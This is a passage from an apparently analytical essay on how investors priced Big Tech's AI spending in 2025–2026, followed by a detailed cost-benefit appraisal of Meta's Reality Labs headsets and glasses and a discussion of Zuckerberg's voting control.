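|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, October 2022 | −24.6% | −0.6% | Higher costs planned | Revenue falling |
| Meta, February 2023 | +23.3% | +1.5% | Costs and capex cut | Good revenue, share buyback |
| Meta, October 2025 | −11.3% | −1.0% | Faster cost growth planned | Good revenue, tax charge |
| Alphabet, October 2026 | −12.6% | −0.3% | Capex below expectations | Revenue and profit missed, search slowed |
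| Amazon, October 2026 | −1.4% | −1.8% | Forecast unchanged | Revenue and profit missed |
| Microsoft, October 2026 | Slightly down | −0.3% | Forecast cut slightly | Revenue and profit beat expectations |

Subtracting the market's return from Amazon's doesn't show conclusively what investors thought of its results. Its shares had already fallen on Thursday, before it reported, perhaps because of Alphabet. On Friday technology shares in the S&P 500 fell 4.2%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tumble amid Big Tech earnings misses, AI spending fears* (2026), which attributes part of the selling to Amazon's and Alphabet's results. If one company's report makes investors doubt AI spending everywhere, the whole market falls, and subtracting the market's return removes some of the effect the analyst wants to measure. Similarly, in July a group of the largest technology shares fell 4.8% the day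 after Alphabet reported, according to Fortune (2026).

Meta's shares fell 6% after its October 2026 results, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). That figure may also come from evening trading, since the article gives Amazon's fall as 7%. The article also reports that Meta was considering raising $95 billion by selling new shares. Share prices generally fall when firms issue new shares, so the possible sale could explain part of the decline.

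### Do investors punish spending?

Dislike of spending alone does not easily explain how investors reacted to Alphabet and Meta in 2026. Alphabet's shares fell in October even though its capex for the quarter was $3.7 billion below what analysts had expected, as Wheatley reports, and it left its forecast for the year unchanged. Worries about spending may still have contributed to the fall, because Alphabet expected to spend significantly more in 2027. The rise in Meta's shares in January, when it forecast a huge increase in capex, is even harder to explain this way.

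A more popular view is that investors punish spending only when they can't see revenue from it. CRE Daily makes this argument about the results of early 2026, when Amazon's shares fell sharply while Google and Meta raised their budgets without similar losses. Microsoft's example seems to fit too. By late July its shares had lost 21% in 2026 because investors feared it was falling behind despite its spending. The shares then rose 9% on strong growth at Azure, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's stock rises 9% on strong Azure revenue growth* (2026). But Microsoft had also kept its capex steady, so the rise could also support the view that investors dislike spending.

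Other cases don't fit. Meta had plenty of visible revenue growth in October 2025, and Alphabet's shares had their worst day ever even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. In October 2026, Microsoft's shares made no lasting gain despite Azure's 48% growth.

Investors seem to have asked whether the company's total future profit, after paying for the spending, looked better or worse than they had assumed. That would explain why Alphabet's shares fell despite a cloud boom. In Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 365 Points on Alphabet's Rare Double Miss*, the Wedbush analyst Ygal Arounian says slower growth in search advertising outweighed everything else in the report. It would also explain why Microsoft's shares gained little from results that many investors may already have expected. This account fits the cases better partly because it is more flexible, and about ten memorable days are too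 few to test it properly.

### Why prices are a poor test of defence

Suppose a firm's shares are worth 1,000 in total. Investors learn that a rival's new product would cost the firm 300 if it did nothing, and on the same day the firm announces that it will spend 100 to prevent 200 of that loss. Its shares fall 20%, to 1,000 − 300 + 200 − 100 = 800, although the spending created a net 100 of value. A second firm faces no threat and spends 200 on a useless project, and its shares also fall from 1,000 to 800.

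The reaction to the first firm's plan also depends on what investors already knew and expected. If they had known about the rival and assumed that the firm would do nothing, its shares would have been worth 700, and the announcement would have raised them by 14%. If they had expected exactly this plan, the shares wouldn't have moved. A firm's shares can therefore fall, rise or stay the same when it announces a worthwhile project.

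Alphabet's fall might have been like the first firm's. The company lost about $500 billion of market value. Morningstar's *Tech Down as Alphabet Slides* (2026) attributes the slower growth in search revenue to AI search. Growth was 3 percentage points below analysts' expectations, a shortfall of about $7 billion a year. Losing that much every year forever, with no cost savings, would reduce Alphabet's value by about $70 billion at a 10% discount rate. Investors must have expected much larger shortfalls in later years.

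A fall of $500 billion is equivalent to losing $50 billion of after-tax profit every year for ever. Investors could have reached that figure by deciding that AI would take much of Google's search profit whatever Google did, or that Google would waste much of its budget for years. If they thought AI had become a bigger threat, the case for defensive spending might even have grown stronger on the day the shares fell. The price is the same in both cases because investors never see what Google would earn without the spending.

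Comparing Alphabet with a company that spends little doesn't provide the missing baseline either. Yu and colleagues note that Apple's shares fell in June 2025, when investors were optimistic about AI and found its new AI features disappointing. When investors worried about an AI bubble around the end of the year, Apple's shares held up better than those of several heavier spenders. Apple had been cautious about AI spending throughout, so the difference came mostly from investors' changing mood about AI. Apple also earns its money from phones, so its experience is little guide to what Google would lose in search.

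An event study can still help when investors already know about the threat and only the spending is a surprise. A firm could make such a study easier by announcing a large change in capex a few weeks before its results. An analyst could also look at news that concerns only one part of the value rule. For example, Meta's shares rose 9% in July 2026 on the report that it might rent out spare computing power. Meta published no earnings that day, so the rise is fairly good evidence that investors had been worried about its servers standing idle, though it doesn't show how much profit the servers protect.

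## A full appraisal of Meta's headsets and glasses, 2014 to 2026

Meta's Reality Labs division lost $100.9 billion between January 2019 and September 2026. Meta can't get that money back by stopping now, so the programme may be worth finishing even if Meta should not have started it. Most of the figures needed to judge either decision come from Meta's accounts, but the most important are forecasts that reasonable people would disagree about.

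### From Oculus to Ray-Ban

Facebook agreed to buy Oculus in March 2014, before Oculus had sold a finished product to consumers. Oculus's first consumer headset, the Rift, went on sale in 2016 and needed a powerful computer. The Quest, released in 2019, worked without one. Its successor, the Quest 2, cost $299 and sold millions of units.

In October 2021, Facebook renamed itself Meta, after the "metaverse", a set of connected virtual worlds in which Zuckerberg expected people to work, play and shop. He hoped the metaverse would reach a billion people within a decade.

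A month before Meta changed its name, it launched a much simpler product with EssilorLuxottica, the eyewear company that owns Ray-Ban. The sunglasses had cameras and speakers but no display. The first version sold poorly. The second, released in October 2023, added an AI assistant and did far better. EssilorLuxottica said it sold more than 7 million pairs of smart glasses in 2025. That autumn, Meta released a model with a small display and a wrist controller. Social Media Today reported at the time that Meta hoped AI glasses would eventually replace smartphones and planned to sell full augmented-reality glasses in 2027.

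Meanwhile, Meta was losing interest in headsets. In January 2026 it laid off about 10% of Reality Labs' staff and closed three virtual-reality studios, according to GamesBeat's *Meta reports $19.2 billion in losses for its Reality Labs “metaverse” division*. In October, Zuckerberg told investors that Meta would "only ship new devices when we have major breakthroughs" in virtual reality. He said Meta would pace this part of its investment to deliver "personal superintelligence" first, his term for a very capable AI assistant for everyone, according to GamesRadar+'s *Don't hold your breath for a sequel to the Meta Quest 3*.

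Meta's next headset is a pair of virtual-reality glasses that weigh about 100 grams and connect by cable to a separate computer. Meta plans to sell them for $1,299.99 from spring 2027, according to Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026). The company has not announced a new Quest.

### What Reality Labs has lost

The table takes the division's results for 2019 to 2023 from Meta's annual reports and those for 2024 and 2025 from Meta (2026). For 2026, it adds the first-half figures from Meta (2026) to the third-quarter loss of $4.129 billion reported in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026). All figures are in billions of dollars.

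| Year | Revenue | Operating loss | Cumulative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2020 | 1.1 | 6.6 | 11.1 |
| 2021 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 21.3 |
| 2022 | 2.2 | 13.7 | 35.0 |
| 2023 | 1.9 | 16.1 | 51.2 |
| 2024 | 2.1 | 17.7 | 68.9 |
| 2025 | 2.2 | 19.2 | 88.1 |
| January–September 2026 | 1.3 | 12.8 | 100.9 |

Press totals are often lower than the table's. TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026) puts the total loss at nearly $88 billion by the end of June, while the table would give $96.7 billion. The difference is about equal to the division's losses in 2019 and the first nine months of 2020, so the lower count probably starts after that. Even the higher figure leaves out the roughly $2 billion Meta paid for Oculus and any losses from 2014 to 2018, because the published figures start in 2019.

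Reality Labs' sales have not grown since 2021, while its loss has almost doubled. It lost about $4.50 for every dollar of revenue in 2021, $8.70 in 2025, and more than $9 in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue that quarter fell 6% from a year earlier, to $443 million, because Meta sold fewer Quest headsets and growth in glasses made up only part of the difference. These figures understate how popular the glasses are, since EssilorLuxottica also sells them and records some of the revenue itself.

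Meta expects Reality Labs to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027. Zuckerberg expects the division to move towards profitability after that, but he hasn't said in what year it will become profitable.

The $100.9 billion also excludes what Meta's shareholders could have earned by investing the money elsewhere. At 10% a year, it would have grown to about $134 billion by now.

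### What dependence on Apple and Google has cost

In his 2015 email, Zuckerberg's main strategic reason for the programme was to escape Apple's and Google's control of phones. Most of the measurable damage to Meta from that control has since come from Apple's tracking rules, which Meta expected to cost it about $10 billion of revenue in 2022. Google announced a plan to limit tracking on Android that year, but abandoned most of it in 2025.

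Nobody outside Meta knows how much of the Apple loss remains. The table gives three possibilities, in billions of dollars. It treats all lost revenue as lost profit, which is the least favourable assumption for Meta, and leaves out the smaller loss in 2021.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss halves every year | 10.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 18.8 |
| Loss stays the same | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 40.0 |
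| Loss grows with advertising revenue | 10.0 | 11.6 | 14.1 | 17.3 | 53.0 |
| Reality Labs' operating loss | 13.7 | 16.1 | 17.7 | 19.2 | 66.8 |

Even on the worst assumption, Apple's rules cost Meta less over those four years than Reality Labs did. The headsets also prevented almost none of that loss, because people kept using Facebook and Instagram on their phones.

Meta's advertising business recovered anyway. Advertising revenue fell slightly to $113.6 billion in 2022, but reached $196.2 billion in 2025. In the first half of 2026, it was $114.4 billion, about as much as in all of 2021. Operating profit from Meta's apps fell from $56.9 billion in 2021 to $42.7 billion in 2022, then rose to $102.5 billion in 2025.

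The dependence cost may persist despite this growth. Meta might be earning $17 billion a year more if Apple had never changed its rules, and outsiders couldn't tell from its accounts. Meta also had to spend money on part of the repair, buying a lot of AI servers to target advertisements with less data. But the recovery does rule out the most pessimistic version of the no-spend baseline, in which Meta's profit would collapse unless it owned a platform. Its apps earn 80% more than they did when Apple's rules arrived, even though Meta still doesn't own a platform that matters to its advertisers.

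Under the value rule, the defensive return on headsets has so far been close to zero. Any case for the programme has to rest on the losses the devices will prevent or the money they will earn.

### What Meta could have done instead

The best defence Meta found was better advertising software for phones it didn't control. Meta would have needed this software even if its headsets had succeeded, because no headset was going to replace the iPhone by 2022.

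Meta could also have made apps for other companies' headsets and waited to see whether the headsets sold. Microsoft did this with Office on phones after its own phones failed. Zuckerberg rejected the idea in 2015 because it would have left Facebook still dependent on other companies' devices. That objection is fair if headsets were about to replace phones, but they weren't, so Meta would have saved most of the money and lost little.

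By 2024 Meta had another option. According to The Information, Google offered to supply it with Android XR, Google's operating system for headsets and glasses, and Meta declined. Accepting would have made Meta rely on one of the two companies it was trying to escape. But Meta's own headset software is built on the open-source version of Android, so it was never completely independent of Google.

It is harder to say whether Meta could have developed the glasses without the headsets. Meta doesn't publish separate losses for the two. If the glasses took a quarter of the money and didn't depend on the rest, Meta could have developed its most popular device for about $25 billion. If the engineers working on the glasses relied on headset research, the saving would have been smaller. The first glasses to sell well had cameras, speakers and an assistant but no display, so they probably used little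 of the most expensive research. The later model with a display and wrist controller probably used more. The wrist technology came from CTRL-labs, a start-up Meta bought in 2019.

### What the spending has to prevent or earn

To pay back the $134 billion at a 10% discount rate, the devices would have to add $13.4 billion a year to Meta's profit forever, starting now, which they obviously don't. If the benefit starts in 2031, when glasses might have begun to replace phones, it would have to be $19.6 billion a year, assuming it is certain. If there is only a one-in-ten chance of getting it, it would have to be $196 billion a year, almost twice what all of Meta's apps earned in 2025.

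Meta also has to pay for the rest of the programme. Its forecasts imply a loss of about $5.7 billion in the last quarter of 2026 and $15 billion in 2027. If the loss then falls by $5 billion a year and ends in 2030, the remaining cost has a present value of about $31 billion, which brings the total to $165 billion.

The table applies the formula for pricing a bet to three sets of assumptions. Under all three, the benefit starts in 2031 and lasts for ever, so each dollar of yearly benefit is worth $6.83 today. All three also include the assumption that stopping now would leave Meta no better placed than if it had never begun.

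| | Sceptical | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that glasses largely replace phones | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| Improvement in Meta's chance of a strong position | 10 points | 25 points | 40 points |
| Yearly value of a strong position | $20 billion | $50 billion | $100 billion |
| Present value of the benefit | $3 billion | $34 billion | $191 billion |
| Gain or loss on the whole programme | −$162 billion | −$131 billion | +$26 billion |
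| Gain or loss from carrying on | −$29 billion | +$3 billion | +$160 billion |

The yearly value of a strong position includes the existing profit it protects and any new profit it brings in. For example, $50 billion a year would equal $100 from each of 500 million people wearing the glasses.

Under the middle assumptions, Meta should not have started the programme, but continuing is now narrowly worthwhile. It should stop if the chance that glasses replace phones is below about 37%. The whole programme pays for itself only in the optimistic case, and not if the benefit starts in 2036 instead of 2031. The benefit would then be worth $119 billion today, and Meta would lose $46 billion even if the other optimistic assumptions held.

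Protecting existing profit isn't enough to justify the spending. Suppose a strong position saved Meta $17.3 billion a year, the highest estimate of what Apple's rules cost it in 2025. With the optimist's odds, that protection would be worth $33 billion today, which would barely cover the remaining cost and is a fifth of the total. A hostile owner of the next platform might do more damage than Apple has, for example by steering people to its own assistant before they open Instagram, but anyone who argues this should estimate how much more. Otherwise the programme needs large new profits, so it has to be judged mainly as a growth investment, even though Zuckerberg defended it mainly as protection.

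Judging a 2014 decision by these figures is a little unfair, because Zuckerberg couldn't have known that the cost would pass $100 billion or that advertising would recover so well. By 2022 he knew much more about the cost and the slow sales, and Meta has lost about two thirds of the money since then.

### The case for the glasses

Defenders of the programme have a better argument now than in 2021. Glasses can capture what the wearer sees and hears, so an AI assistant could answer a question about a broken boiler without the wearer having to describe it or take out a phone. Zuckerberg said in July 2025 that people without AI glasses might one day be at a "cognitive disadvantage". If assistants become the main way people use computers, the company that makes the glasses may also decide which assistant the wearer uses.

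In Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg said that Reality Labs was now focused on personal superintelligence and that Muse would come to the glasses in November. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse in a month and a half, and about a quarter of them used it on any given day. Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was more than $200. Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more per user than Meta's existing apps, which bring in several hundred dollars a year from each American user.

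Muse achieved these impressive figures on phones. Zuckerberg said it had been first in the App Store almost every day. So Apple, the company Meta most wanted to escape, distributed Meta's most important new product and didn't stop it from becoming popular. A defender can reply that Muse now depends on Apple just as Facebook did, and that Apple would have a reason to interfere because Muse competes with its own assistant. This reply is reasonable, but it would be stronger if the glasses worked without a phone, and most of them still need an app on an iPhone or Android phone.

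That reliance has already caused trouble, because Apple's own watches and earphones can do things with an iPhone that other companies' devices can't. Meta asked Apple for access under Europe's Digital Markets Act, making 15 requests by Apple's count, and in 2025 the European Commission ordered Apple to open features such as notifications and easier pairing to rival devices. Using regulation to reduce its dependence on Apple is much cheaper for Meta than building a platform, at least in Europe.

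The second argument is that what Meta learned from headsets carries over. Zuckerberg still believes that holographic images in everyday glasses "will come through VR first". The new virtual-reality glasses are some evidence for this, since they weigh 100 grams and do what once required a bulky headset, although Meta had to move the computer into a separate box. The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) reports that Meta also says it took less than a year to take Muse Charm, a small gadget for talking to its assistant, from idea to finished hardware. An experienced hardware team would help explain that speed, but plenty of start-ups have also made small gadgets quickly without $100 billion of past losses.

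Defenders also point out that rivals have followed Meta. Apple released its Vision Pro headset in 2024, Samsung released one running Google's Android XR in 2025, and Google is working on glasses with eyewear brands. Valve, which runs the largest store for computer games, also has a headset. It would be surprising if all of these companies were wrong to see some promise in headsets and glasses.

When rivals copy Meta, the platform becomes more likely to arrive, but Meta may become less likely to control it. Apple and Google can make glasses work closely with phones that billions of people already own. Someone defending Meta's spending might raise the chance of arrival in the table from 40% to 60% because rivals are investing, but might also have to cut the improvement in Meta's position from 25 points to 15. The benefit would then fall from $34 billion to $31 billion, and Meta would no longer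 gain anything by carrying on.

### The case against

John Carmack, a game programmer, was Oculus's chief technology officer when Facebook bought it. At Meta's conference in October 2021, he said he had argued internally against every attempt to build a metaverse since before the purchase. He thought setting out to build one would attract people who liked designing grand systems in the abstract, and that Meta should work on specific products people would use. When he left in December 2022, he wrote to colleagues that the Quest 2 headset was close to what he had wanted from the start. But he thought the organisation worked at "half the effectiveness" that would satisfy him, and wrote that "we constantly self-sabotage and squander effort".

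Carmack believed in virtual reality, so his complaint is mostly about how much Meta spent, and it can be tested against the table. If Meta could have got the same results for half the money, and the remaining spending stayed the same, the programme's total cost would be about $98 billion instead of $165 billion. That would greatly improve the optimistic case, but on the middle assumptions Meta would still lose $64 billion, so inefficiency can't be the whole problem.

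In October 2022, Altimeter, an investment firm that owned more than 2 million Meta shares, published an open letter to Meta. Altimeter's founder, Brad Gerstner, wrote that Meta had too many people and too many ideas, and called an estimated investment of more than $100 billion in an unknown future "super-sized and terrifying". He asked Meta to cut staff costs by at least 20% and yearly capex by at least $5 billion, and to limit metaverse spending to $5 billion a year. He thought this would double free cash flow to $40 billion a year. He didn't object to Meta's spending on AI.

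Zuckerberg followed much of Gerstner's first two pieces of advice. Meta's headcount fell by 22% in 2023, and its capex was lower than in 2022. He ignored the third. If Meta had held Reality Labs' loss to $5 billion a year from the start of 2023, it would have saved $47 billion by September 2026. Gerstner's limit might have led Meta to drop both the headsets and the glasses, or to drop only the headsets, as it has partly done anyway.

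His letter was more convincing about cost than about risk, because he chose a $5 billion limit without estimating how much Meta might lose to a rival's platform. But he asked Meta to shrink the bet rather than abandon it, which is how a firm should treat an option when it doesn't yet know whether the platform will arrive. His limit looks about right, or even generous, given the figures since then.

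Meta's definition of success has also kept changing, which makes the appraisal harder. In 2017 Zuckerberg wanted to get a billion people into virtual reality. In 2021 the goal was the metaverse, and in 2026 it is personal superintelligence, with glasses as one way to reach it. Meta had good reasons for each change, and it made sense to learn from the popularity of its sunglasses. But Adner and Levinthal warned that a team that can find a new purpose never has to admit that the old one failed. AI glasses were not part of the case for buying Oculus, so their success doesn't show that the purchase was a good decision.

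As a stopping rule, the new policy on headsets has the same weakness. Meta will ship a headset only after a "major breakthrough", but Zuckerberg has not defined the term, and he decides whether Meta has made one. The forecast loss of about $15 billion in 2027 is more useful because anyone can check it.

### Why investors couldn't stop it

Zuckerberg owns about 13.4% of Meta but has about 60.6% of the votes, according to Gerut (2026), in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*. Most of his shares are Class B, which carry ten votes each, while ordinary Class A shares carry one. He can therefore choose the whole board by himself, so a hostile bidder couldn't replace it.

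By November 2022, Meta's shares had fallen by three quarters from their peak, a drop that would have made most chief executives worry about losing their jobs. Investors who disliked Reality Labs could write letters or sell their shares. Selling lowered the price but gave no one the power to change the budget, and Zuckerberg could wait until advertising recovered.

Zuckerberg's control will probably last. In October 2026, Meta announced Class C shares, which have no votes and which it can use to pay staff, buy companies or raise money. Meta can issue them without reducing his voting power (Hoffman, 2026, *Meta's new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI*). He wasn't close to losing his majority before this. Gerut reports that Meta could have raised about $700 billion by selling ordinary shares before he lost it. The main threat to his control listed in the company's filing was a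 proposed California wealth tax, which might have forced him to sell shares, but even then he could have kept about 53% of the votes.

The independent directors did have some influence. They negotiated with Zuckerberg for months over shares and where he would live, and at one point discussed resigning. As part of the agreement, he committed to living in California, or wherever Meta has its headquarters, for eight years, according to *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes* (Gioino, 2026). But the reported terms don't limit what he can spend on headsets, glasses or AI.

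### Wasted cash or a protected bet

The economist Michael Jensen explained in a 1986 paper why a company with plenty of cash might waste it. He defined "free cash flow" more narrowly than accountants do, as the cash left over after a firm has funded every project that earns at least its cost of capital. Shareholders would be better off if managers paid this money out. But managers like to run bigger organisations, and a company with its own cash doesn't have to persuade outsiders that a project is good. Jensen's main example was the oil industry. After prices rose in the 1970s, oil companies kept exploring even when exploration no longer earned an adequate return, and they also bought retailers and makers of office equipment. He thought debt and the threat of a takeover were the best protection, because debt forces managers to pay out cash and a takeover can remove them.

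Meta fits the description in several ways. Its apps produced far more cash than they needed, it had little debt, and nobody could take it over. Zuckerberg's share of Reality Labs' losses is large, about $13.5 billion before tax, but the other shareholders bore the remaining 87%. If he values being the person who built the next platform, he gets all of that benefit for 13% of the cost.

The timing also partly fits. Meta's free cash flow, in the ordinary sense, was $52.1 billion in 2024 and $43.6 billion in 2025, and Reality Labs' loss grew. By the third quarter of 2026, free cash flow was minus $2.1 billion, and long-term debt had risen from $28.8 billion at the end of 2024 to $83.7 billion by June. Now that Meta needs the money for AI, Zuckerberg is cutting back on headsets. But free cash flow also fell by about half in 2022, and Reality Labs' loss rose by more than a third that year. Scarce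 cash doesn't seem to have been enough to make Zuckerberg cut back until he had a rival project he wanted more.

Jensen's theory explains Meta's payouts to shareholders less well. In 2024 Meta spent $30.1 billion on share buybacks and $5.1 billion on dividends, about twice what Reality Labs lost. A manager who only wanted a bigger company would have kept that money. Some of the buybacks did help Zuckerberg keep his share of the votes, because they offset the new shares Meta gave to staff.

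The opposing argument is that investors can misjudge long projects, and that a founder they can't remove is free to ignore them. The economist Jeremy Stein showed in a 1988 paper how the threat of a takeover could push managers to favour early profits over more valuable later ones if shareholders couldn't see what the later ones were worth. The legal scholars Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani argued in 2016 that a founder may have a valuable vision that they can't prove to others in advance, and that investors knowingly accept the founder's control in exchange for a share of the result.

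Meta's history offers some support for founder control. Zuckerberg turned down Yahoo's offer of about $1 billion for Facebook in 2006, and in 2012 he agreed within days to buy Instagram at a price many people thought absurd. A chief executive who had to convince sceptical shareholders might have got both decisions wrong. But these decisions are famous because they worked. The same freedom also led to Reality Labs' losses on headsets, and any judgement of founder control should include them.

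Broader evidence tends to support Jensen. In a 2009 study of American companies with two classes of shares, Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie found that the wider the gap between insiders' votes and their ownership, the less outside shareholders valued an extra dollar of the company's cash, and the less capital spending added to the value of the shares. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that companies with two classes of shares were worth more than similar companies with one class around the time they listed, but lost that advantage as they aged. That pattern makes sense if a founder's vision is most useful early on. Meta listed in 2012, and selling Class C shares would widen the gap between Zuckerberg's votes and his ownership.

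These are averages, and an exceptional founder could still be worth following. An investor who thinks Zuckerberg is one should allow for a few very expensive failures when deciding what to pay for the shares. Other shareholders who want the losses to stop have to rely on his forecast, because they will have no way to make him cut spending if Reality Labs loses $20 billion in 2027 instead of $15 billion.
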